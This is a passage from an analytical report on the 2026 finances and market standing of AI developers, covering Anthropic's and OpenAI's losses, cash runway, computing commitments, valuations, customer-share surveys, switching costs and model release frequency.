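Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Its operating loss over those nine months was $1.26 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Nearly all of the rest of the nine-month net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

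Suppose a company borrows $100 through a note that the lender can convert into 10 shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $50, the 10 shares are worth $500, and so is the note. If the company carries the note at its current value, its debt grows by $400 and it records a $400 loss, although no cash has left the company. When the lender converts, the debt disappears and the lender owns 10 shares.

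The loss therefore grows as investors become more optimistic about the company, and a collapse in Anthropic's value would have produced an accounting profit. Existing shareholders bear a real cost because they have given up $500 of shares for $100, but that cost doesn't affect whether Claude makes money. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's notes had in effect already converted by the time it filed.

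The same rise in value can appear as a gain in an investor's accounts. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Amazon filing quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

### How long the cash lasts

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending, including spending on buildings and equipment, exceeds the cash it takes in. It can differ widely from the reported loss. OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025 but burned only $8 billion, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). A loss can exceed cash burn when a company pays employees partly in shares or has bills that are not yet due.

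The usual measure of endurance is the runway:

runway = cash on hand ÷ yearly cash burn.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That gives a runway of 2.9 years. But both inputs are leaks, and the answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

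| Assumption | Cash | Yearly burn | Runway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burn expected for 2026 | $130bn | $45bn | 2.9 years |
| Burn forecast for 2027 | $130bn | $40bn | 3.3 years |
| Pace of April to December 2026 | $130bn | $55bn | 2.4 years |
| Cash of $100bn, the floor 杨 gives for the end of September | $100bn | $45bn | 2.2 years |
| 2027 revenue of $50bn, with spending as planned | $130bn | $95bn | 1.4 years |

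The third row reflects how unevenly OpenAI spent in 2026. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves more than $41 billion for the other three quarters.

The last row is the most worrying. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion, but its run rate stayed near $50 billion in October and November. If revenue remained there and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn an extra $55 billion. That estimate is pessimistic, because serving fewer customers costs less and OpenAI would presumably cut back. I still put more weight on the lower half of the table than on the simple division, since the forecast for 2026 was much too low.

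The formula is not useful for Anthropic, because the company was not burning cash. Its cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 杨. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then received $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). These total about $264 billion, twice what OpenAI reportedly has.

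### Commitments to buy computing power

A runway based on this year's burn ignores bills that the company has already agreed to pay later. Anthropic's are enormous. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. MarketWatch gives the schedule:

| Payments due | Amount | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
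| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $70bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7bn | $116bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9bn | $30bn |

Anthropic can easily pay the first year's bill, but from late 2027 the average yearly bill exceeds the company's October 2026 annual revenue run rate of $81 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, computing took up a little over half of revenue. To keep that share at about half, Anthropic would need revenue of around $230 billion a year, nearly three times the October rate.

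A rough stress test is to suppose that growth stops altogether. At $81 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $344 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. It would owe $447.5 billion for computing and perhaps another $98 billion for everything else, if other costs stayed near their average for 2026. The shortfall of about $200 billion is less than the $264 billion it can draw on, so Anthropic could apparently survive four years without growth. If revenue fell by a fifth and stayed there, the money would run out around the end of 2030. (This assumes that Anthropic needs no computing beyond its contracts and can use its whole credit line.)

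Outsiders cannot run the same test on OpenAI because it has not published a schedule. Reports often describe about $750 billion as its computing commitments, but *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) describes this as projected spending by 2030, which would be easier to cut than contracted spending. The known contracts include 6 gigawatts of data center capacity from Oracle, $138 billion over eight years with Amazon, and an additional $250 billion with Microsoft with no disclosed timetable, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张).

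OpenAI's $130 billion would cover about a sixth of the $750 billion, so customers and new investors would have to provide the rest. A company presentation from July 2026 forecast $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure, and a total cash burn of $278 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. If revenue were 10% lower and OpenAI could not reduce its spending, the burn would rise by $84 billion, or 30%.

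The forecast burn had fallen since May, from about $305 billion, even though the computing plans had grown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, explains that partners finance much of the construction, so their spending does not count as OpenAI's burn. OpenAI still has to pay the partners to use what they build. A low burn figure can therefore reflect good results, but it can also hide obligations.

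Long contracts also spare a developer from having to buy computing power at short notice, which was expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter. A developer that cannot get enough has to turn customers away or postpone research. In September 2026 OpenAI still considered itself very short of computing power, according to 鲍 and 张, who also cite Nvidia's chief executive as putting chip supply at about 70% of demand. But a fixed price is an advantage only while market prices stay high. By early December, a headline in The Information described unsold servers and falling rental rates. If rates keep falling, a rival that waited could rent the same capacity for less.

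A contract's termination terms matter as much as its size. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital, which draws on SpaceX's filing. Anthropic's firm commitment is therefore closer to $4 billion, and it could lose the capacity on the same notice.

### Chips, megawatts and contracts

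Computing power limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. That makes it a useful indicator of what a developer will be able to do next year, while revenue mostly reflects models it has already built. Outsiders measure computing power in three ways, all of them incomplete.

A chip count is the most direct measure of computing power, but chips differ greatly in speed. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors, so its total would mean little unless the counts were converted to a common unit of performance. Developers also rarely publish their chip counts.

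Electricity use is easier to observe because a large data center needs permits, power lines and visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the power of individual sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so converting megawatts into computing power requires knowing which chips a site uses. Satellite images also don't show who is using the computers. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 2, so crediting the whole site to SpaceX's Grok would overstate SpaceX's computing power and understate Anthropic's. It is even harder to tell from outside how a developer divides its chips between serving customers and training new models.

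Contracts can show who will use the capacity, but much of it does not exist yet. OpenAI has contracted for 6 gigawatts from Oracle, more than six times the size of Colossus 2, and most of it is still under development. OpenAI's site in Pike County, Ohio, could eventually provide about 8 gigawatts, but only the first 800 megawatts should be running by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Shortages of land, power and buildings could delay any of these projects.

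Tallies of contracts also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared $517 billion of computing deals at Anthropic, a count by The Information, with $750 billion at OpenAI. Less than two months later, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in its own filing. New deals probably account for some of the increase, and the earlier count may have missed existing ones. The September comparison set an incomplete list of contracts against a forecast, so it could not show that OpenAI had secured more capacity. Even with Anthropic's corrected total, the dollar figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because Anthropic's payments run to 2045 and OpenAI's forecast stops at 2030.

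### Developers inside larger companies

Runway is a poor measure for Google, Meta or Amazon, because their other businesses can fund AI models for as long as management and shareholders are willing. These companies can also borrow on good terms. The Bank of England estimates that AI-related bonds from the largest technology companies will exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive.

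Google's and Amazon's accounts do not allow a direct comparison of profit. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, so no outside customer sets a price for that computing. Amazon sells Claude through its cloud, and those sales add to Amazon's results without showing how well its own Nova models are doing commercially.

Owning computers also affects a company's accounts differently from renting them. Suppose one company buys $5 billion of equipment that lasts five years, and another rents similar equipment for $1.3 billion a year. In the first year, the owner pays $5 billion in cash but records a cost of only $1 billion, while the renter pays and records $1.3 billion. The owner therefore looks more profitable that year despite spending far more cash. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX's AI business spent $16.44 billion on equipment and construction in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue.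 Part of that spending is for capacity it leases to others, not for Grok.

Computing capacity and the quality of released models are therefore better indicators for these companies than margins. Anthropic is moving in the same direction with dedicated infrastructure it calls Anthropic Direct, so its accounts may become harder to compare over time. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by MarketWatch, thinks the shift will test Anthropic's record of using capital efficiently.

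### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several of the companies that sell computing power to developers also own shares in them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced $30 billion of investment from Nvidia, $50 billion from Amazon, and computing deals with both. Nvidia later agreed to back the first phase of the Ohio project with up to $105 billion. The buyers in Anthropic's $26.0 billion private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

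In the simplest case, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the developer reports a successful funding round. Both look stronger, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. If people later pay enough to use the models, the investment has brought forward real demand. If they don't, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its stake in the developer.

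How much this inflates demand depends on the size of the investment relative to the purchases. Anthropic's suppliers invested $26.0 billion, equal to 37% of its commitments for the next year but only 3% of its total commitments. Anthropic also has tens of billions of dollars in revenue from customers. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI equals 36% of their eight-year contract. These ratios are rough upper limits on the share of purchases funded by suppliers, because a developer can spend the money on something else. They suggest that supplier money matters a lot in the short run, especially for OpenAI, but that most of the money for planned spending would have to come from elsewhere.

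The Bank of England warned in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It put the total potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). That total covers existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not an estimate of losses. The Bank is concerned that trouble at one company could spread to its lenders, suppliers and customers. These ties also make demand for AI harder to judge, because one project can appear as a developer's commitment, in a cloud company's order book and in a chipmaker's forecast, though the Bank did not find that demand was fictitious.

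Oracle bears some of the risk that AI developers will cut their spending. Its customers have contracted to buy $638 billion of services, according to 鲍 and 张, but it has to build the data centers first and plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares to help pay for them. If a customer as large as OpenAI cut its plans, Oracle would still have to repay its lenders.

### Valuations

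A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years, how much risk they will accept, and what they could earn elsewhere. A valuation is not money the company can spend or a measure of how good its current models are.

The sale of a small fraction of a company's shares can set the price of all of them. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, but the public offering included only about 6% of its shares. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price between $70 and $78. The shares sold for $83, and the $5 above the top of that range added about $90 billion to the valuation without any change to Claude.

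Reported valuations of Anthropic also differ. Dina, citing the Financial Times, put its market value at $1.4 trillion on December 2, below its value at the listing price. Two days later, Forlini reported that the shares were 45% above the listing price, which implies a market value of about $2.2 trillion. The stock is volatile, but a rise that large in two days seems unlikely, so one of the figures may be out of date or count the shares differently.

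Comparing valuation with revenue is a little more informative. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth about 18 times its October run rate. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times its run rate, or about 18 times if it counted partner sales in full. On the second measure, investors would be paying the same for a dollar of sales at both companies, although OpenAI's losses are far larger. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

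PitchBook (2026) reached a similar view midyear, concluding that one of the two companies was mispriced. It divided each company's valuation by its quality score, which was 8.2 out of 10 for Anthropic and 4.8 for OpenAI. This calculation assumes that a company with twice the score should be worth twice as much, and there is no particular reason to believe that. A company with a low score could still have a larger future market.

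The higher a company's valuation, the smaller the stake it has to sell to raise a given sum. Raising $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion means giving up about 1.6% of the company, compared with about 3.1% at half that valuation. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion and has given investors more time to decide. Even if it succeeds, the money would cover little more than five months of cash burn at the 2026 rate, so OpenAI will need its revenue to grow or its investors to keep putting in money.

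## Shares of customers, spending and use

Outsiders learn who a developer's customers are, and whether they also pay a rival, from surveys of buyers, payment records and data from services that pass requests to many models. In late 2026 the leading company differed between these sources, mostly because they count different things.

### Menlo's survey of business spending

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) is a venture capital firm's annual report on what businesses spend on AI. Its most quoted estimates divide up the money that businesses pay for API access:

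| Share of business API spending | 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Google's API sales probably grew even though its share fell by more than half. Menlo estimates that total business spending on using AI rose 5.4-fold in a year, to an annual rate of $177 billion. If API spending grew as fast, Google's API sales more than doubled.

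The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for Menlo's report between September 8 and 26, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Menlo's previous edition, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), describes how such answers were turned into dollar figures. Respondents reported what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo then weighted the answers by the size of each company or application and compared the results with published financial figures.

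The weight given to each customer can substantially change a developer's estimated market share. Suppose one company spends $1 million on AI and runs 80% of its work on developer A's models, while another spends $9 million and runs 20% on A's. A simple average gives A 50% of the market. Weighting by spending gives it $2.6 million out of $10 million, or 26%.

If Menlo used the same method in 2026, a few respondents could change the result. Payment data suggest that about 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on the two leaders. A random sample of 400 businesses would include about four of these, though Menlo probably reached more because it looks for larger companies. Workloads are also an imperfect measure of spending, because the same job costs more on an expensive model. The comparison with published financial figures should correct some of these errors, but it also means that Menlo's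 shares do not independently confirm Anthropic's lead in revenue.

Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first in its survey and put OpenAI at 27%. Seven weeks later, in January 2026, Wang, Kahl and Xu of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. They surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and found that OpenAI received the largest share of spending on models, about 56%.

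The 29-point gap could have arisen without either firm distorting its results. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups, including the AI coding companies that are among Anthropic's heaviest users, while Menlo included start-ups' applications. Neither sample is random, and a firm's contacts and its view of which customers matter may both lean toward the companies it has invested in. Survey estimates like these can depend heavily on the choice of respondents.

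### Ramp's payment records

Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can observe purchases directly. Ramp (2026) publishes a monthly index covering more than 85,000 US businesses. A business counts as a developer's customer in any month it pays that developer anything, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $2 million bill for tokens.

In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI business (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Overall, 56.8% paid for AI. Anthropic first passed OpenAI on this measure in April, when 34.4% paid Anthropic (VentureBeat, 2026, *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*).

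Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) calls the company's customers more "tech-forward" than other US businesses. It put AI adoption among them at 50.4%, compared with 18.9% nationally in the government's survey. Part of that gap comes from the government's question, since some businesses that pay for AI apparently answer that they do not use it. Adoption among Ramp's customers also varies widely by industry, from 33% in hotels and restaurants to 80% in the information sector. The breakdown by size implies that more than half of the customers are small businesses. The data exclude foreign companies and companies that do not pay their bills through Ramp, which probably include most of the largest corporations.

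Ramp's data misses some AI use even among its own customers. Ramp accepts the criticism that its customers are more likely than other businesses to adopt AI, but replies that its data also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. This affects Google most, because many businesses get Gemini as part of a Google Workspace plan, as Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud may also appear only as an Amazon customer, unless its bill names the model. These gaps make Ramp's data a poor guide to Google's position. They matter less for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, although a sample with many technology companies probably favors Anthropic, which is strongest in coding.

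The number of customers is also a poor guide to spending. The median business that pays for AI spends $16.32 per employee per month, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200. SpaceX's AI business saw its share of Ramp's customers rise by 2.2 percentage points in October alone, but it received only 2.2% of token spending in a separate Ramp sample. Many of its new customers are presumably still trying it out.

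That token sample covers businesses that manage their AI bills with Ramp's software, and Ramp warns that it is not representative. In the week ending October 23, Anthropic had 60.5% of spending, OpenAI 35.1% and Google 1.9%. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares are close to Menlo's, which gives Menlo's figures some support because Ramp's come from bills instead of respondents' estimates.

The sample is volatile, though. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had 51.3% of spending and OpenAI had 44.2%. Most of the change came from prices, since OpenAI's share of tokens fell by only 3 points. Given the growth of the whole sample, these shares imply that OpenAI processed about 27% more tokens for about 14% less money.

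Anthropic's own accounts show that its run rate rose by 14% in October, which provides a check on Ramp's spending data. Kharazian found that spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by 0.5% that month, less than the 2.1% he found for OpenAI, whose run rate was flat. Ramp's weekly sample implies growth of about 28% for Anthropic over four weeks. The run rate also covers subscriptions and foreign customers, so the figures should not match exactly, but 0.5% is far too low and 28% is far too high.

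Ramp also revises its figures as late transactions arrive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put August spending by the top 1% at $7,205 per employee, down 9.7% from $7,976 in July. Fortune (2026) reported the fall alongside Kharazian's description of a "crack in the AI thesis". Ramp's index now gives $8,568 for August, above the original July figure. The reported drop may therefore not have happened, although the July figure may also have been revised upward.

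### OpenRouter and open-weight models

OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection and forwards each request to the model they choose. Chinese open-weight models reportedly drew about 66% of its activity in July 2026, while Menlo Ventures gives open models from all countries 4% of business API spending. Both figures can be roughly right, since OpenRouter's rankings count tokens and Menlo's figure measures spending by businesses.

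Price explains part of the gap. 岳 cites Menlo's averages of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Menlo estimates that open models handle 19% of US businesses' tokens. Out of every 100 million tokens, then, 19 million go to open models and cost $2.47, and 81 million go to closed models and cost $56.70. Open models receive 4.2% of the money. The same prices applied to OpenRouter give a different result:

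| | Open models' share of tokens | Their share of spending at Menlo's prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses (Menlo) | 19% | 4% |
| OpenRouter, if activity means tokens | 66% | 26% |

Price accounts for the whole difference between Menlo's two figures, but OpenRouter's figure would still be 26% instead of 4%. The rest of the gap must come from who uses OpenRouter.

Tully and colleagues treat OpenRouter as a gauge of start-ups and independent developers, who tend to watch costs closely and can change models quickly. Larger businesses have been warier of Chinese open models, which handled only about 1% of businesses' API usage in late 2025. By September 2026 these models took 89% of business spending on open models, with Moonshot's Kimi alone at 61%, but businesses spent very little on open models overall.

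Routing also skews the sample toward open-weight models. A company with a direct contract with Anthropic or OpenAI has little reason to go through OpenRouter, so much closed-model use bypasses it. A dozen hosting companies may sell the same open-weight model at different prices, and a router makes it easy to choose among them. Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses paying for AI used any routing service in August, and some of those used it to reach closed models.

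Menlo's estimate, by contrast, may understate open models' share, because its 2025 market total left out payments to hosting companies such as Fireworks, which receive much of the money spent on open models. Companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines pay for chips and electricity rather than tokens, and neither OpenRouter's data nor Ramp's count of routing customers includes them.

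The mix is very different on Vercel's AI Gateway, another routing service. Anthropic had 30% of tokens and 65.1% of spending there in July 2026, and DeepSeek was second by tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. By those shares, Anthropic's customers paid about 4.4 times as much per token as customers of other AI developers. (TechRadar compares Anthropic with the overall average, but the 4.4 figure fits only a comparison with the other developers.) OpenRouter's rankings are therefore best read as a sign of what cost-conscious developers are trying rather than as market shares. According to Sacra, OpenRouter itself cautions that tokens do not translate directly into requests, users or spending.

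### Consumer use

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, and the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the same month, Sacra reports. A monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. For example, an app that 400 million people use every day and another 600 million open once a month has 1 billion monthly users, but only about 550 million in a typical week. Gemini's weekly audience is therefore smaller than ChatGPT's, perhaps by a lot. However, the app figure excludes people who use Gemini only inside Google Search or other Google products.

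The closest published figure for Claude is a count of customers. Anthropic had about 40 million customers who each paid less than $100,000 over the twelve months to September. Together they paid about $9.2 billion, an average of $230 each. A year of Claude Pro costs $240, so most of them are presumably individual subscribers. ChatGPT has at least 25 times as many users, but most of them pay nothing, and at the August rate its advertising brought in only about $1 a year per weekly user.

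| What is counted | Leader | Compared with | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | ChatGPT, over 1bn a week | Gemini, over 1bn a month | August 2026 |
| US businesses that pay (Ramp) | Anthropic, 44.8% | OpenAI, 40.6% | October 2026 |
| Large companies using the models in live products or operations (Wang and colleagues) | OpenAI, 78% | Anthropic, 44% | January 2026 |
| Activity on OpenRouter | Chinese open-weight models, about 66% | All other models, about 34% | July 2026 |
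| Business API spending (Menlo) | Anthropic, 55% | OpenAI, 31% | September 2026 |

Measured concentration also depends on whether shares are based on usage or spending. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is near 1,150 for the usage data in Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, but above 4,000 for Menlo's shares of spending.

Shares of spending are the most relevant to a developer's ability to pay for its next model. Shares of users matter more for lines of business that are still small, such as advertising, where OpenAI and Google have an audience that Anthropic lacks.

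### Several suppliers and the cost of switching

Many customers appear in more than one company's count. Among businesses on Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. These shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both companies. That is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. Among the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 81% were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

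A developer can therefore lose most of a customer's business without losing the customer. If a company with an annual budget of $1 million cuts the share it spends on Claude from 80% to 20%, Anthropic loses $600,000 a year, but Ramp still counts the company as a customer of both developers.

Moving work to another model costs money even when a company already buys from both suppliers, because engineers have to rewrite instructions, reconnect tools and test the results. The amount of work depends more on how complicated the product is than on how heavily it uses the model. Suppose a rival is 20% cheaper. A company that spends $1 million a month on models would save $200,000 a month, so a switch that costs $600,000 would pay for itself in three months. A company that spends $10,000 a month would need two and a half years to recover a switching cost of $60,000, and by then both models would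 be long out of date. The largest customers therefore often have the most to gain from switching, and losing them would reduce a developer's revenue the most.

Switching costs can also grow with use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a market with two periods. In the first, a company builds a product on an established developer's model and learns how that model behaves and fails. In the second, a rival model arrives. The company's experience makes it easier to stay with the established developer than to switch, unless much of that experience carries over to the rival's model. When this learning effect is strong enough, the established developer does best by charging a low price at first, because early use ties the customer to it and lets it earn the money back later. A price cut can therefore be an investment in keeping customers as well as a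 sign of pressure from rivals. The analysis is theoretical and does not measure how strong the effect is in practice.

In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) expects customers to depend most on one model when they have designed a product around its special features, the amount of text it can handle or a customized version of it. Companies are increasingly adopting software that connects a product to several models and makes switching between them easier. But Wang and colleagues found that switching costs were rising in early 2026, and that many companies kept older OpenAI models because they worked well enough.

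BigDATAwire reported that in Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Yet Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. These findings can both be true because, in a market growing this fast, loyal customers protect a developer's revenue but do little to protect its lead. For example, a leader with $50 of a $100 market has a 50% share. If the market grows to $300 and the leader keeps every old customer but wins only 20% of the new spending, it ends up with $90, or 30%.

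Large companies do not seem to choose mainly on price. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) found that total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors at the largest companies, and that 64% of them expected to spend more with their current providers over the next year. But Ramp heard from businesses that were making cheaper models the default for their staff. A company can do this without changing developer, for example by moving from Opus to Sonnet, and the developer's revenue still falls.

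Contracts offer AI developers limited protection against losing customers. Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026) found that technology contracts in general were getting shorter. Executives said 55% had historically lasted 25 to 36 months, compared with 25% now. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, explained the reluctance to commit by saying that "someone can jump over everybody else" with a new invention.

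Anthropic has responded by offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, according to Kahn. Its contracted future revenue rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. The September figure equals only about ten weeks of revenue at that month's run rate, and a fifth of what Anthropic owes for computing over the following year.

High spending by existing customers protects a developer less than it appears to, because customers who can increase their use quickly can usually reduce it quickly too. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 out of 10 for the durability of its advantage over rivals, partly for its 10.6-point lead over OpenAI on a coding test. Such a lead lasts only until a rival releases a better model. PitchBook also estimated that existing customers were spending 40% to 70% more than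 a year earlier, far below the ninefold increase in Anthropic's filing.

### Dependence on a few large buyers

In 2025, two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* identifies them as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), Anthropic's filing did not name them and the names began as investors' guesses. If the guesses are right, Anthropic depended heavily on two coding products that also offer its rivals' models and compete with its own Claude Code.

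That dependence has since eased. Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest brought in about 25% over the nine months but 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If the five were the same companies throughout and their share was the same in the first and second quarters, they spent only about 6% more in the third quarter than in the second, while all other customers spent over 60% more. Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown would then have come mostly from its largest customers.

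Only 11,900 customers spent more than $100,000 a year, but they supplied 74% of revenue over the twelve months to September, an average of $2.2 million each. Coding probably accounts for a large part of that. Claude Enterprise users who do not code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). On Ramp, engineering teams were responsible for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but he expects customer service to rely on cheaper models.

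Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. The company may have to enforce these rules more strictly, which would reduce its sales.

Kharazian finds that 1% of the businesses on Ramp supply 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from that group. If those businesses cut their spending by a quarter, the two developers would lose 20% of that revenue, and the other 99% would have to double their spending to replace it. OpenAI has some protection because consumers supply about half of its total revenue, but Anthropic has much less. Most of the heaviest spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Losing any one customer would now hurt Anthropic less than in 2025, but a fall in venture funding would affect many of its largest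 buyers at the same time.

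## Release frequency and model rankings

Observers track how often each developer releases a model and where it ranks, because customers who already pay two developers can move their work whenever one of them releases a better model. This information is public on launch day, long before revenue figures come out. But the release count depends on what developers choose to call a new model, and the ranking depends on how testing companies score it.

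### Four measures of pace

The simplest measure of release frequency is the number of releases in a given period. This counts a small, cheap model the same as a flagship, so a second measure is the number of days between comparable releases, such as successive flagships. Two more measures require a ranking of models. One is the number of days a developer's models stay in first place. The other is matching time, the number of days until a rival releases a model that scores at least as high.

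Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index, a closely watched ranking that combines nine tests. Most of the dates below come from its launch articles. Others come from Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) and, for Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. All scores use the version of the index introduced on October 27.

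| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55 or less |
| September 2 | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | not reported |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| September 22 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | not reported |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| September 29 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 |
| September 30 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon (selected users; public on October 13) | 50 |
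| October 28 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users) | 59 |
| October or November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | not reported |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | first, above GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |
| November 18 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |

The four measures for these 78 days are:

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
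| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Days between comparable releases | 69 (Fable 5.1 to 5.2) | 75 (GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra) | 28 (Argon to Carbon), 21 (Carbon to Neon) |
| Days in first place | 66, including 15 tied | 15, all tied | 12 |
| Days until a rival matched its model | 36 (Opus 5.5) | 19 (GPT-6 Astra) | 12 (Carbon) |

(The third row uses the version of the index in force at the time and assumes that each model took its place on the day it came out.)

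Anthropic released the fewest models but was first or tied for first most of the time, so release frequency was a poor guide to who had the best model, at least over this period.

### What counts as a release

OpenAI's total of five releases could be three or six under different counting rules. It falls to three if GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which launched together, count as one release and GPT-6 Sol, which GPT-6.1 Sol replaced after only a week, is left out. It rises to six if the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra is added to the full list. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also seem to have appeared in these weeks and would raise Anthropic's total to five. A model that quickly replaces another can still be a substantial improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports a gain of 4 points at a 31% lower cost per task.

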